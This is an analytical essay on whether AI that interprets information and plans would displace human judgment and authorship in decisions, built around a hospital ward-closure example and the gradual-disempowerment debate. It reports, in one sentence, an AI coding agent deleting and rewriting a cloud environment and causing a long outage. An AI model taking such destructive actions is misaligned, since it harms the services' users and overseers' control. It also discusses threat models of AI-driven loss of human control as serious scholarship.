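# Whether AI that interprets and plans would remove humans from the loop between information and action

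## What is the loop between information and action, and what does a human do in it?

People and institutions pursue their goals by gathering information, deciding what it means, choosing what to do and doing it. The results become information for the next round. Writers on automation, management and war call this kind of cycle a loop. Machines have long worked in the loop, mostly at its two ends, where sensors and databases gather information and engines and robots act. Large language models and other recent AI systems can also do the steps in between, interpreting the information and planning what to do.

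Some people conclude that humans could keep the formal authority to approve decisions while no longer supplying the judgments and goals behind them. Others reply that human interpretation and oversight will stay central however capable the machines become. Much of the disagreement comes from the phrase "in the loop", which has several meanings. They are easier to separate in an ordinary case, such as a hospital board that has to choose which ward to close because money is short.

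### The stages

In the widely cited *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each function can be automated to a different degree, on a scale of ten levels. At the lowest level the human does everything. Further up, the computer narrows the options, then suggests one, then carries that one out if the human approves. One level above that, the human has only a limited time to veto. At the top the computer decides and acts without regard to the human. A hospital that automated the functions to different degrees might collect its bed figures automatically, have a finance team analyse them, let the board decide what to do and use software to rebook patients.

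Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". A finance officer who used to build the occupancy tables by hand and now checks tables that a program builds has a different job, and she probably knows different things about the wards.

The economist Herbert Simon had described a similar process in management. As Harrison, a management scholar, quotes him, decision making consists of finding occasions for a decision, finding possible courses of action and choosing among them. Simon called these phases intelligence (in the sense of scouting), design and choice, and *Understanding the Legacy of Herbert Simon to Decision Support Systems* (Pomerol and Adam, 2008) lists review as a fourth. Simon's scheme adds design as a separate job. Somebody has to come up with the options, and a board that receives a paper comparing the eye, stroke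 and geriatric wards is unlikely to vote for keeping all three and sharing their night staff if the paper doesn't include that option.

John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and strategist, gave the middle of the loop the most attention. His cycle consists of observing, orienting, deciding and acting (OODA). According to Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, Boyd was using the phrase by the mid-1970s and still described the cycle as a straight sequence in 1989. He sketched it only in the early 1990s, for his last briefing. In the version of the sketch printed in *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, orientation is the most detailed part. It includes a person's cultural traditions, genetic heritage and previous experiences, along with new information and the work of analysis and synthesis. Arrows for "implicit guidance and control" run from orientation back to observation and forward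 to action. How people are oriented therefore affects what they look for, and it can lead them to act without a separate decision. The sketch labels the decision "hypothesis" and the action "test".

Popular accounts of Boyd's work leave out most of this. INFORMS (2010), the professional society for operations research, complained that people often reduce his work to "the shorter OODA loop always wins". If orientation matters as much as the diagram implies, a side that completes the loop faster with a wrong picture of events gains little.

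The three schemes line up roughly as follows.

| Step in the loop | Parasuraman and colleagues | Simon | Boyd | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | acquiring information | intelligence | observe | counting beds, costs and readmissions |
| Interpretation | analysing information | intelligence and design | orient | working out why a ward is half empty and what the hospital could do about it |
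| Choice | selecting a decision | choice | decide | weighing the options and voting |
| Action | carrying it out | follows the choice | act | moving patients and staff |

The rows do not match exactly. Parasuraman and colleagues count narrowing a list of options as decision selection, while Simon places finding the options in design. Here, "interpretation" means all the work of deciding what matters in the information, what explains it and which options it opens.

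There is also some doubt about how well such schemes describe real work. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the human factors researcher David Kaber, agreed that automation models based on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. Boards surely don't work in a more orderly way than control rooms, since someone might name a ward first and look for the figures afterwards. It is safer to treat the stages as a list of jobs that somebody or something has to do than as a fixed sequence.

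### Goals above the loop

In all of these schemes the goal is largely a given. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) starts from the goal instead, and defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where the goals are not a foregone conclusion. Under this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does. Nor does anyone control a lottery win without cheating, because no honest method reliably produces one.

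In their terms, an entity is whatever sets the goals, and a system is whatever the entity uses to reach them. An entity can be a person, a company, a loose research community or, if its behaviour is goal-directed enough, an AI. In the hospital, the board is the entity, and the staff, buildings, budget and software make up the system. The two can overlap. A board member who also runs a department belongs to both, because they help set the hospital's goals and help carry them out.

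To be in control, an entity has to meet four requirements. One is the ability to set goals and to revise them when they fail or stop serving their purpose. Goals here have levels, with ideals at the top, followed by strategic, tactical and operational goals. For a hospital board, "care for the people of this district" is an ideal, "stay solvent" is strategic, "close a ward" is tactical and "stop admissions on Monday" is operational. If closing a ward saves no money, a board in control can drop that goal and keep the ones above it.

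The system also needs a working control loop, which Chin and colleagues divide into sensing, decision-making and intervention. They don't treat interpretation as a separate category. They place a false picture built from correct data under failures of sensing, and the need for a good model of the environment under decision-making. This makes it easy to overlook interpretation as a separate task that a machine could take over.

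A system also needs what the cyberneticist Ross Ashby called requisite variety, a range of responses wide enough to match the conditions it faces. A heating system too weak for a blizzard lacks it. So does a powerful one that somebody has configured never to run at full strength, because only the responses a system will actually use count. A hospital whose own rules forbid it to open its spare beds has the same problem.

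The last requirement is that sub-goals line up with the goals they serve. Chin and colleagues give the example of a delivery company that pays a bonus for parcels delivered but counts barcode scans, so a driver can scan a parcel at the address and keep it. The same problem can arise without theft, as when a hospital's finance department saves money by closing a ward and patients fill the emergency department's corridors as a result.

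They also express the idea as a function, *f*(*g*, *s*), which takes a goal *g* and a system *s* and returns "yes" when the goal is plausible and the system has a high chance of reaching it. An entity is in control of a goal *g* if it has some system *s* available for which *f*(*g*, *s*) is "yes". Control is therefore always a particular entity's control of a particular goal. For example, a hospital can be in control of its budget but have lost control of its waiting times.

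Chin and colleagues argue that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, because it is enough for one of the four requirements to fail. Much of the other writing about loss of control concerns AI systems that escape human constraint. Their examples include courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence and research journals swamped with fake submissions, where judges and editors face more than they can sift but no AI runs the court or the journal. By their account, an Amazon coding agent called Kiro also deleted and rewrote a cloud environment in December 2025, causing an outage of over 13 hours in which people lost control of the services that depended on it, without the agent gaining any. Forty thousand machine-written replies to a public consultation would be enough for the hospital to lose control, because its board could no longer find out what residents think.

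The account is less help in the opposite case, where everything works but the goals come from the machine. Chin and colleagues note that AI can encourage people to set bad goals even with a human in the loop, and that this danger is worst for strategic goals, which are hard to prove wrong until long after they are set. But they also say that control implies nothing about whether goals are good, and they are willing to attribute goals to an entity from its behaviour alone. If a hospital board adopts whatever priorities its software proposes, and the hospital then meets them reliably, the definition gives no clear way to tell whether those goals are the board's own.

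### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for human involvement instead describe who can stop an action. With a human *in* the loop, a person approves each action before it happens. With a human *on* the loop, the system acts without waiting for approval, but a person watches and can intervene. With humans *out* of the loop, the system acts without approval or supervision. On the ten-level scale, the level at which the computer acts only after approval puts a human in the loop, and the level that allows a limited time for a veto puts a human on the loop. These terms often come up in arguments about weapons, including LLM-based agents that help to pick targets, and about legal duties of oversight.

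All three labels concern the last step before action. They don't depend on who gathered the facts, explained them or drew up the options. The hospital board is in the loop because it votes on the closure, and it would still be in the loop if a program had done everything before the vote.

### Final say, influence and authorship

"Human in the loop" therefore covers at least three things. The *final say* is the formal power to approve or reject a proposed action, whoever prepared it. A person has *causal influence* if the outcome would have been different had they acted or judged differently. A person has *authorship* of a goal or decision if their own reasons and values are a main part of why it is what it is. These often go together, so one phrase can usually stand for all three, but at every stage of the ward decision a person can have one without another.

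We can start with the goal. The health authority has demanded a saving, and the board, which had the final say, has approved a plan to find it by closing a ward. But if the words "close a ward" came from a template that the planning software fills in, and no member asked whether there were other ways to save, then the members approved the goal while putting very little thought into it.

Nobody votes on what data to collect, though that choice can shape the decision. Years ago an engineer set up the hospital database to record occupied beds but not referrals that a ward had turned away. Her choice may now decide which ward looks unnecessary. She has a great deal of influence on the closure, but she is not an author of it, because she had no view about wards. Chin and colleagues describe a bus company that cuts routes using data from its timetable app, in which elderly passengers hardly appear.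 Whoever chose that data helped decide which routes to cut, probably without meaning to.

At the stage of interpretation, the software attributes the geriatric ward's 60 per cent occupancy to low demand and puts the ward at the top of the list for closure. The ward manager knows that the other beds are empty because several nurses left and the hospital never replaced them. She thinks the ward needs staff and that closing it would be a mistake. If the board accepts the software's explanation, it still has the final say, but the explanation has already largely determined its decision. If the manager persuades the board, she becomes one of the people who most shaped the decision, even though she has no vote on it.

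Influence and authorship are easiest to confuse when a choice is made. Two boards might receive the same software recommendation to close the eye ward. One approves it in four minutes and would have approved whatever the software ranked first. The other spends a month on it. Its members argue about how much extra travel they can ask of frail patients, have the analysis redone with more weight on travel time, and find that the eye ward is still the first choice for closure. Both boards had the final say, and neither changed the result. But the slower board's decision rests largely on its own reasons, because it would have refused if it had reached a different answer on travel. Counting how often each board overrules the software would not show this difference.

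Here too, people can influence an outcome without being its author. If a board rejects the recommendation because its meeting has overrun, and so closes the next ward on the list, it has changed the outcome for a reason unrelated to the wards.

In the action stage, the booking software stops admissions to the ward. Nurses can override it for single patients, which puts them on the loop, but they don't decide whether the ward closes. The board still has the formal power to reopen the ward, but after two months the specialist staff have found other jobs, so reopening it would be much harder. The next round of figures will show no patients in the ward because it is closed, and a careless reader, human or machine, could take that as proof that the closure was right.

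People can have authorship of a decision without doing every stage by hand. A board that has argued out its priorities, written them down and let software apply them may have more authorship than one that reads two hundred pages and votes with the recommendation because it is tired. Boards have always borrowed reasons from accountants, doctors and consultants. A borrowed reason can become a person's own if she understands it, tests it against what she cares about and would drop it if it failed the test. Outsiders can't easily tell whether this has happened, since the minutes usually record only the vote.

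## Why would automating interpretation be different from automating labour?

The power loom replaced weavers' manual work, but the mill owner still decided what cloth to make. In most later automation, too, machines did a narrow task and people moved to the tasks around it. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone still has to know which calculation is worth doing. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could break this pattern because it can increasingly do the calculation and also work out when and how to use it. Displaced workers would then have fewer new tasks to move to, and the tasks they lost would include deciding what the machines should do.

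The historian Yuval Noah Harari makes a bolder claim in his book *Nexus* (2024) and in interviews about it. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, he says AI "is not a tool. It's an agent". He argues that people decide what a printing press prints and which city an atom bomb is dropped on, but an AI can start to make such choices itself. He also told Edwards, in an interview for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, that AI is the first technology to create new ideas by itself. It might, for example, invent financial devices that no human can understand or regulate.

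AI differs from older machines more in coming up with ideas than in making decisions, since software was rejecting loan applications long before anyone would have called it an agent. A machine that supplies the explanations and the options largely determines what is left for people to decide. Robinson, in *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, objects that AI only simulates thinking. That may be so, but a simulated explanation can still lead a hospital board to close a ward.

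### The argument in five premises

The argument that AI could displace humans from the middle of the loop has five premises:

1. What people do depends on what they notice, what they take it to mean and which options they see.
2. AI can supply all of this faster, more cheaply or better than people can.
3. People who only approve or reject what AI supplies have little independent basis for refusing.
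4. People revise their goals in the light of interpretations, so whoever interprets comes to shape the goals.
5. Competition penalises people and institutions that stop to interpret for themselves.

Writers draw three conclusions from premises like these. The mildest is that humans will contribute less to decisions. A stronger one is that their final say will become a formality. The strongest is that humans will no longer be able to reset society's goals. Writers can easily argue for the first and then write as if they had established the third.

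### Noticing, explaining and finding options

Premise 1 is the least controversial. Sociologists have a version of it, the Thomas theorem, which states that people respond to their interpretation of a situation, and that the interpretation has real effects even when it is wrong. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) uses the example of a bank run. If customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they all withdraw their money and it fails, even if its accounts were sound. Anyone who can change what the customers believe can therefore save the bank or make it fail without touching its money.

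This is why Harari thinks AI needs no robot army to become powerful. He points out that the best corporate tax lawyer in the United States would be helpless in the savannah but has enormous power inside the American legal system. He thinks AI systems are gaining power in the same way, as "AI bureaucrats" inside banks, newspapers and ministries. His main evidence is social media. Companies set their algorithms to increase user engagement, and the algorithms found that hate and fear kept people on the site. The example supports premises 1 and 2 fairly well, because the software found a means that, by Harari's account, no executive had intended. It is weaker evidence that machines set goals, since the executives chose engagement.

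One of the oldest objections to handing interpretation and strategy to computers doesn't depend on how good they are at it. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s and then became a critic of his field. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he granted that machines might become very capable. He wrote, in a passage quoted in *Judging Computation*, that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments but "ought not be given such tasks". According to Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025), he said that some acts of thought "ought to be attempted only by humans", however intelligent machines become.

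Weizenbaum had at least two reasons for wanting to keep some decisions from computers. One was a distinction between deciding and choosing. As SSRC's *Computer Power and Human Reason* explains it, deciding is a computation that somebody can in principle program, while choosing comes from judgment, which includes emotions and other things that nobody can calculate. His other reason was that nobody understands large programs well enough to rely on them. University of St Andrews' *What computers shouldn't do*, a teaching page on his views, lists law cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning among these decisions. To illustrate the second reason, it notes that someone can know how the chess computer Deep Blue works and still not know why it made a particular move against Kasparov.

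Better machine performance would not weaken the first reason, because Weizenbaum's claim was about what people ought to do for themselves. The second would lose much of its force if machines could explain their reasoning clearly and truthfully. Weizenbaum argued that people should not give such decisions away. Neither reason is a prediction about whether they will, but under the displacement argument they probably will.

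### What is approval worth?

Premise 3 is about the people left with the final say. Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, developed a version of this premise for governments. He uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms gather and organise the data behind decisions, and in doing so limit what the people inside the system can do. Even if officials stay in the loop, they may be "ill-equipped to second-guess" a recommendation that depends on factors too complex for humans to follow.

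Danaher uses the example of an Amazon warehouse. Amazon's software puts each item on whatever shelf has room and tracks it by barcode, whereas people have traditionally stored similar things together. The method is apparently much more efficient, and the workers know what it is for. But they can't find anything without directions from the software, and if they suspected a mistake, they would have nothing to check the directions against.

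Danaher thinks this would damage the legitimacy of government, because a legitimate procedure has to let people take part in it and understand it, and growing reliance on algorithms reduces their ability to do either. Danaher argues that a state that coerces people owes them more than a rough idea of what a system does, such as that the tax office's software picks out likely evaders, and that they should be able to examine the factors the system uses.

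Danaher doubts that openness alone would solve the problem. Companies and agencies have reasons to keep their algorithms secret, even programmers often can't explain why their machine-learning systems produced a result, and each new algorithm runs on top of many others. But he doesn't recommend removing the systems, which may catch tax evaders whom an understaffed agency would miss and could be less biased than officials. He considers several ways to keep both the algorithms and human participation, starting with human review, and concludes that none is likely to be enough by itself, though some combination might be.

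The warehouse also shows where premise 3 is weak. Amazon's managers can't follow the placement of every item any better than the workers can, but they can count late orders and drop the software if it does badly. People can have good reason to refuse a system they don't understand, as long as the results come quickly and everyone agrees on what a good result is. Strategic decisions often meet neither condition. A hospital may wait years to find out whether closing a ward was wise, and it never sees what would have happened if the ward had stayed open.

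An AI system's good track record can make matters worse. In the preprint *The Decision No One Authored*, Walton (2026), an independent researcher who also runs an AI company, imagines a recruiter who receives a ranked shortlist from an AI system. The system learned from the firm's old hiring records to predict who will be a "high performer". The recruiter can override any ranking, and the firm can name her as the person responsible. But she has never examined the definition of merit behind the list, and she treats whom to hire, and on what grounds, as already decided.

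If the list is usually good, the recruiter can reasonably check it less, so she is likely to have stopped looking by the time it goes wrong. Walton compares this to the space shuttle *Challenger*. A component repeatedly operated outside its tested limits, and engineers and managers came to treat each safe return as evidence that the limits were safe to cross. The recruiter is a thought experiment, and only experiments on deference can show how often real people behave like her. Walton also concedes that an ordinary statistical formula could contain an unexamined definition of merit just as well. The new problem is that a fluent, finished-looking answer makes the definition harder to notice.

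### From 400 proposals to five

We can roughly quantify how much of a choice a filter makes. Suppose the hospital asks its staff for ways to save money and gets 400 proposals. An AI system cuts the list to five, and the board picks one.

In information theory, one bit of selection halves a set of equally likely options, so choosing one of 400 proposals takes log₂(400) = 8.6 bits. The system supplied log₂(400/5) = log₂(80) = 6.3 bits by cutting the 400 to five, and the board supplied the other log₂(5) = 2.3 bits by choosing among the five. The board therefore did about 27% of the selecting, even though it had all of the final say.

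If the system had sent the board one proposal to approve or reject, the board would have supplied at most one bit of information, and a full bit only if "yes" and "no" were equally likely. A board that approves 95% of proposals supplies about 0.3 bits each time, because its answer is easy to predict.

The 27% depends on several assumptions, including that all the options are equally likely. Perhaps 350 of the proposals were duplicates or illegal, and anyone would have thrown them out. If we start from the 50 serious ones, the board supplied 2.3 of the 5.6 bits, or 41%. The 27% can also overstate the board's share. If the board picks the top proposal 90% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time, its choice supplies only about 0.7 bits.

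The calculation also leaves out how much each choice matters. The five finalists might all be versions of closing the same ward, in which case the system had already settled the main question and the board chose only the details. Or the system might have rejected 395 minor proposals, such as changes to stationery, and left the board to decide whether the hospital keeps its emergency department.

Most importantly, the number of bits doesn't show whose reasons determined the shortlist. Much of the filtering carries out the board's own priorities if the board told the system to drop any proposal that would make cancer patients wait longer, but very little of it does if the criteria came from the software supplier and nobody at the hospital has read them. The number would also be the same if a human adviser had drawn up the shortlist. It measures something close to causal influence, and only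 over the proposals that somebody thought to make.

### How interpretations change goals

Premise 4 extends the argument from single decisions to the goals behind them. Suppose the hospital wants to shorten its waiting times. The software attributes the delays to missed appointments, so the board sets a target for missed appointments. A year later the software finds that patients who live far away miss the most appointments and suggests seeing them by telephone, so the board sets a target for telephone appointments. Each step is sensible if the explanation is right, and the board votes for every one. But after two years, the software's explanations have led the hospital to work hard towards something that no board member would have named as a goal at the start.

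Nothing has necessarily gone wrong here. A board in control revises its goals, and its highest ideal, caring for the people of the district, hasn't changed. The example supports a modest form of premise 4 that is hard to deny, in which interpretations shape the lower goals that serve as means to higher ones. Humans would lose their hold on society's goals only if interpretations also shaped the ideals, or if the lower goals drifted so far that the ideals no longer constrained them.

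In his conversation with Edwards, Harari distinguished the question of what is true, which institutions of experts should answer, from the question of what people want, on which democracy gives everyone an equal voice. On this view, AI could take over much of the fact-finding without affecting what people want.

People get many of their wants from the culture around them. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of individual freedom, which many modern Westerners regard as central to a good life and which many earlier cultures would have found wrong or incomprehensible. If AI systems came to write most of the stories and the news, they could affect what people want as well as what they believe. Weizenbaum had a related worry about an earlier generation of computers. In a line quoted in Invention & Technology's *Joe and Eliza*, he wrote, "We can count, but we are rapidly forgetting how to say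 what is worth ..." In a passage quoted in *The Limits of Computation*, he wrote that computers had "reinforced and amplified" pressures that were already pushing people towards a more mechanistic image of themselves.

The strong form of premise 4 also requires the interpretations to be consistent with each other. If a board uses two AI systems from rival suppliers, and one attributes the delays to missed appointments while the other attributes them to a shortage of nurses, the board will have to do some of the interpretation itself.

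### Why not stop and think?

A hospital, company or government that disliked this could slow down and have people interpret the information instead. Premise 5 is that doing so would put it at a disadvantage. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make better and faster decisions about investments and supply chains, which could make companies that insist on strict human oversight uncompetitive. States face similar pressure from rival states. People may also stop learning skills they expect machines to take over, leaving fewer people able to check the machines later.

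Competition could lead companies to stop human reviews even if no manager is lazy or reckless. Suppose that a human review of each decision costs a company £200 and catches every mistake, and that a mistake costs £10,000. Reviewing pays for itself as long as the system errs in more than 2% of cases. If the error rate falls to 0.5%, each £200 review saves only £50 on average, so a rival that skips the reviews is £150 better off per decision.

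However, the company only counts its own losses. If some of the damage falls on customers, or if the system pursues the wrong goal very efficiently, then the £10,000 is too low and the company drops the reviews too early. A regulator could correct this by making the company liable for the rest of the damage. The pressure is also much weaker where nobody can easily take over the work. A court that deliberates slowly doesn't lose its cases to a faster court, though it may face demands to clear its backlog.

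### When institutions no longer need people

Competition explains why people might hand over interpretation, but not why they couldn't take it back. To explain that, Kulveit and colleagues look at why institutions have served people. People steer institutions deliberately, for example by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on human work and thought, which has given them a reason to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than deliberate steering, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

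About 60% of US national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP. Most people can buy what they want because they can do work that someone will pay for. States need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that relies on human police has to consider that they might refuse an order. Even harmful ideas have had a limit, because a culture that ruined its people tended to die out with them.

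If AI does the work, these reasons weaken. The closest existing comparison is with rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and need less from their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as evidence that a government has less reason to listen to its people when it depends on them less. The comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't show that income decides everything, since Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and is still one.

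*Gradual Disempowerment* distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have a shrinking share of influence. Elections continue and politicians "ostensibly" make the decisions, while AI systems advise them on which laws to pass, draft those laws and explain existing law. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle even to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Both could happen without any AI seeking power or deceiving anyone, even if every system did what its owner asked.

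### Which conclusion needs which premises

| Conclusion | Premises it needs | What else has to be true | How people could recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans contribute less to decisions | 1 and 2 | People choose to use the AI | Do more of the work themselves |
| Their final say becomes a formality | 1, 2 and 3 | They have no other check, such as quick results | Replace the people who approve, or give them an independent source of advice |
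| They can no longer reset society's goals | All five | Human influence fails in the economy, culture and the state together, and people can't restore it | Nobody is left with the power to do it |

The first conclusion describes what happens whenever people use a good tool, and it may be entirely welcome. The second is worse, because nobody would catch bad decisions and, if Danaher is right, governments would have less claim to be obeyed. But as long as humans can still reset the larger goals, somebody outside the failing institution can repair it. Voters can dismiss a minister who signs whatever the software drafts, and a health authority can replace a hospital board.

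The third conclusion is a catastrophic risk because it removes that outside help. A goal that was wrong from the start, or became wrong later, could then stay in place indefinitely. Harari argues that switching the machines off would be unrealistic, since nobody can shut down all the world's armies, hospitals and schools at once. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could plausibly end in human extinction, because people need substantial resources to live and would have no way to insist on getting them.

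Evidence for the first two conclusions therefore does not establish the third. If a thousand boards approved everything their software recommended, that would show that premise 3 often holds, but not that the boards' countries had lost the ability to change course.

### Objections to gradual disempowerment

Most of the published criticism concerns this last and largest step. The economist Tyler Cowen called the paper one of the smarter arguments he had seen but remained far from convinced. He asked in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), "When were humans ever in control to begin with?" He pointed out that any single person already has almost no bargaining power against the rest of society, yet society rarely gangs up on anyone except criminals. He saw no real argument that AI systems would gang up on humans either. He thought Chinese and American systems seemed unlikely to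 collude, and that cheap copies of leading models suggested a future with many owners and lasting checks and balances.

His opening question has some force, since no person or committee has ever steered a whole society. But Kulveit and colleagues only claim that institutions have responded to people, which can be true even if nobody is in charge. Their argument also doesn't require AI systems to collude, because if every company and state has the same incentive to do without people, they can all move in the same direction without any agreement. The comparison with a lone individual is also less reassuring than it looks, since society may leave her alone partly because it needs people like her.

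Kulveit and colleagues respond to the point about checks and balances by arguing that one institution can corrupt another as easily as restrain it, as when tobacco companies used money to influence policy and public attitudes. Using a healthy institution to protect people from a failing one can also leave them more vulnerable. If people lose their wages and the state supports them from taxes on AI, they come to depend on the state's goodwill just as it stops depending on their taxes. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit complains that critics keep moving this problem from one institution to another, which he calls a shell game. When he asks about the economy, they say the state will redistribute. When he asks about the state, they point to culture and democracy, and when he asks about culture, they return to economics or government.

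The most detailed criticism is researcher Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that people may stop earning wages, but notes that humans own the capital. If AI systems do all the work, the income goes to their owners, who can have AI invest it for them, and governments can tax it. Fewer people would then hold power, but some humans still would. He also can't see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose control if truthful AI advisers warned them in time, since they would have a strong incentive to make a deal with one another. He guesses that all humans losing power, even though AI reliably does what people want, is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

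In the replies collected under *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit answers that people can formally own something without having real power over it. Britain still collects taxes in the name of the King, who has little say in how the government spends them. Property rights hold only while a state enforces them, so the argument again depends more on the state. And an AI that a government builds will probably serve the government as an institution, rather than whoever nominally heads it. Another participant objects that the history of kings losing power looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual one, since Charles I was executed and rebels overthrew James II. This is a good objection, but it weakens the example more than the distinction between owning something and controlling it.

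Another disagreement is about whether handing over decisions would be bad at all. Davidson thinks that humans are often selfish and incompetent, and that refusing to hand control to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. He cares whether the decisions are good for people, or are what people would have wanted. Someone who cares about authorship also wants a person's own reasons to play a part in the decision, which they may not do even when the decision is exactly what she would have wanted. Even by Davidson's standard, somebody has to be able to notice and respond if the AI is less well aligned than it seemed. He does find one version of the paper's story coherent, in which AI systems don't seek power but are still somewhat misaligned, companies gain by using them anyway, and people adopt beliefs that make this feel acceptable.

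Jedlička objects that stories of gradual disempowerment include plenty of feedback that makes the problem worse and none that slows it down. People appear in them as onlookers, although people have often resisted new machines, from the Luddites, who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, to the American screenwriters who demanded limits on AI in 2023. A single worldwide slide into disempowerment also seems unlikely to him, because the European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States does, and China's government tightly controls how companies deploy it.

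This is a fair criticism of the claim that the process would be smooth and global, and it makes premise 5 look less inevitable. Kulveit and colleagues mention revolt, but they expect that governments with AI surveillance could prevent it. The historical cases are also less reassuring than Jedlička suggests. The Luddites had little lasting effect, as he acknowledges, and a screenwriters' strike works because studios need screenwriters. Such resistance is strongest while institutions still depend on the people who resist, so it would have to come before AI can do most of their work.

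## Why might human judgment remain central however good the AI is?

Cowen, Davidson and Jedlička mostly argue about what would follow if AI took over interpretation. Other critics doubt that it can. They think people will keep some part of every important decision however good AI becomes, though they disagree about which part.

### Forecasts and payoffs

The economists' version starts from ordinary decision theory. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, separate prediction, which fills in missing information from what is known, from judgment, which works out how good or bad each result would be. A rational decision maker then picks the action *a* with the highest value of

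Σ *p*(*s*) · *u*(*a*, *s*)

Here *s* is a possible state of the world, *p*(*s*) is the probability that machines assign to it, and *u*(*a*, *s*) is the payoff that people assign to taking action *a* in that state. The sum is over all possible states.

Two councils can read the same flood forecast correctly and make opposite decisions because they weigh the possible losses differently. Suppose a forecasting system puts the chance of a flood tonight at 30%. One council rates the loss from an evacuation at 1 and the loss from a flood that catches people unwarned at 10. Doing nothing has an expected loss of 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the council evacuates, as it would at any probability above 10%. A second council has two nursing homes and one narrow road out of town, so it rates the loss from an evacuation at 4. Its expected loss from doing nothing is also 3, which is less than 4, so it waits. It would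 evacuate only if the probability were above 40%.

Agrawal and colleagues use a model to argue that good human judgment becomes more valuable when a machine's forecasts can distinguish more situations. A council with no forecast has to respond the same way every time the river rises. If a forecast can distinguish a slow flood from a flash flood at night, the council can treat them differently, but somebody has to work out the best response to each. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, compare this to people buying more butter when bread gets cheaper.

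But better prediction sometimes makes judgment less important. If the flood forecast were certain, both councils would evacuate before a flood and stay at home otherwise, so their disagreement about the cost of evacuating would stop mattering. Similarly, Agrawal and colleagues describe a bank that has to weigh the harm of refusing an honest customer against the harm of missing a fraud only when it is unsure whether the customer is honest. Better prediction therefore creates some trade-offs and removes others, and in their model prediction and judgment are usually complements but sometimes substitutes.

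Goldfarb and Lindsay expect war to be a field where people matter most, because the data are poor and the goals are hard to agree on. They sort military tasks like this:

| | Plenty of data | Little data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear goals | Machines do well (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (firing on the wrong target) |
| Difficult judgments | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People do better (strategy, command) |

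If an army's AI becomes good at solving one problem, a clever opponent will present it with a different one or tamper with its data. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect even junior soldiers to need more political understanding than before. In their later *International Security* article, *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they conclude that relying on AI will make the human element in war "even more important, not less".

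### Who fills in the formula?

The formula requires values but does not specify whether a person must supply them. In 2019, Agrawal and colleagues wrote, "We assume that only humans can do judgment." Their reason was that no AI could then work out what people want. In an extract that O'Reilly published from their book *Prediction Machines*, they state the claim as fact.

Even in their own account, though, people can write their judgment into software once they know what to do in a given state, which is how a self-driving car can act without human input. Goldfarb and Lindsay note that if a diagnosis has one standard treatment, a system's designer can settle the treatment in advance for every patient, but that diabetes and depression vary too much for this. Agrawal and colleagues add that when people make more judgments, programmers get more chances to study and copy them. Growing demand for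 human judgment also gives people a good reason to develop substitutes for it.

By 2025 the economists had become less categorical. In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) divide judgment into noticing that something could be improved and knowing what to do in a given situation. They find that tools such as AI always make the first more valuable, but not necessarily the second. They also write that generative AI "provides aspects of both types of judgment". A month later, in *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Euchner and Agrawal, 2025), Agrawal still maintained that only people can weigh values and trade-offs. The two positions are compatible if only people have the values but AI can guess them well, in which case a busy council may settle for the AI's guess.

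AI can also supply the states and the options. Goldfarb and Lindsay equate prediction with the "orient" step of Boyd's loop, but Boyd's orientation covers far more than a probability. Suppose the second council's software lists two options, evacuating everyone and evacuating nobody. The council compares their expected costs, 4 and 3, and waits. It could also have moved only the people in the lowest streets, at a cost of 1.5, which would have cut the damage from a flood from 10 to 2. The expected cost would then have been 1.5 + 0.3 × 2 = 2.1, lower than for either listed option. Thinking of this third option changes the best decision, even though the forecast and the council's values stay the same.

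The council also needs a source for the 4, since few councillors would know such a number offhand. If they ask an AI system what an evacuation costs, it might add up the lost trade, the overtime and the likely injuries to frail residents, but leave out the people who will ignore the next warning after a false alarm. If the council accepts that total, the AI has supplied *u* as well as *p*.

Some behavioural economists see this as an opportunity. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues propose algorithms that act as "thought partners" and help people work out what they would choose if they had all the available information and thought carefully. A system could ask the councillors how many false alarms they would accept to prevent one drowning, and point out where their answers conflict. Used like this, AI could make the decision more their own, but it would make it less so if they also asked the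 system to answer the questions.

### Operating and interpreting

*Can machines replace human workers?* (Fernandez Macias, 2026), a working paper from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, divides labour in general into two parts. The operational part is carrying out steps that somebody can specify, and the agentic part is interpreting situations, exercising judgment, adapting and innovating. Fernandez Macias argues that machines can replace only the operational part. Whether a machine can take over a job therefore depends on how an employer has organised it.

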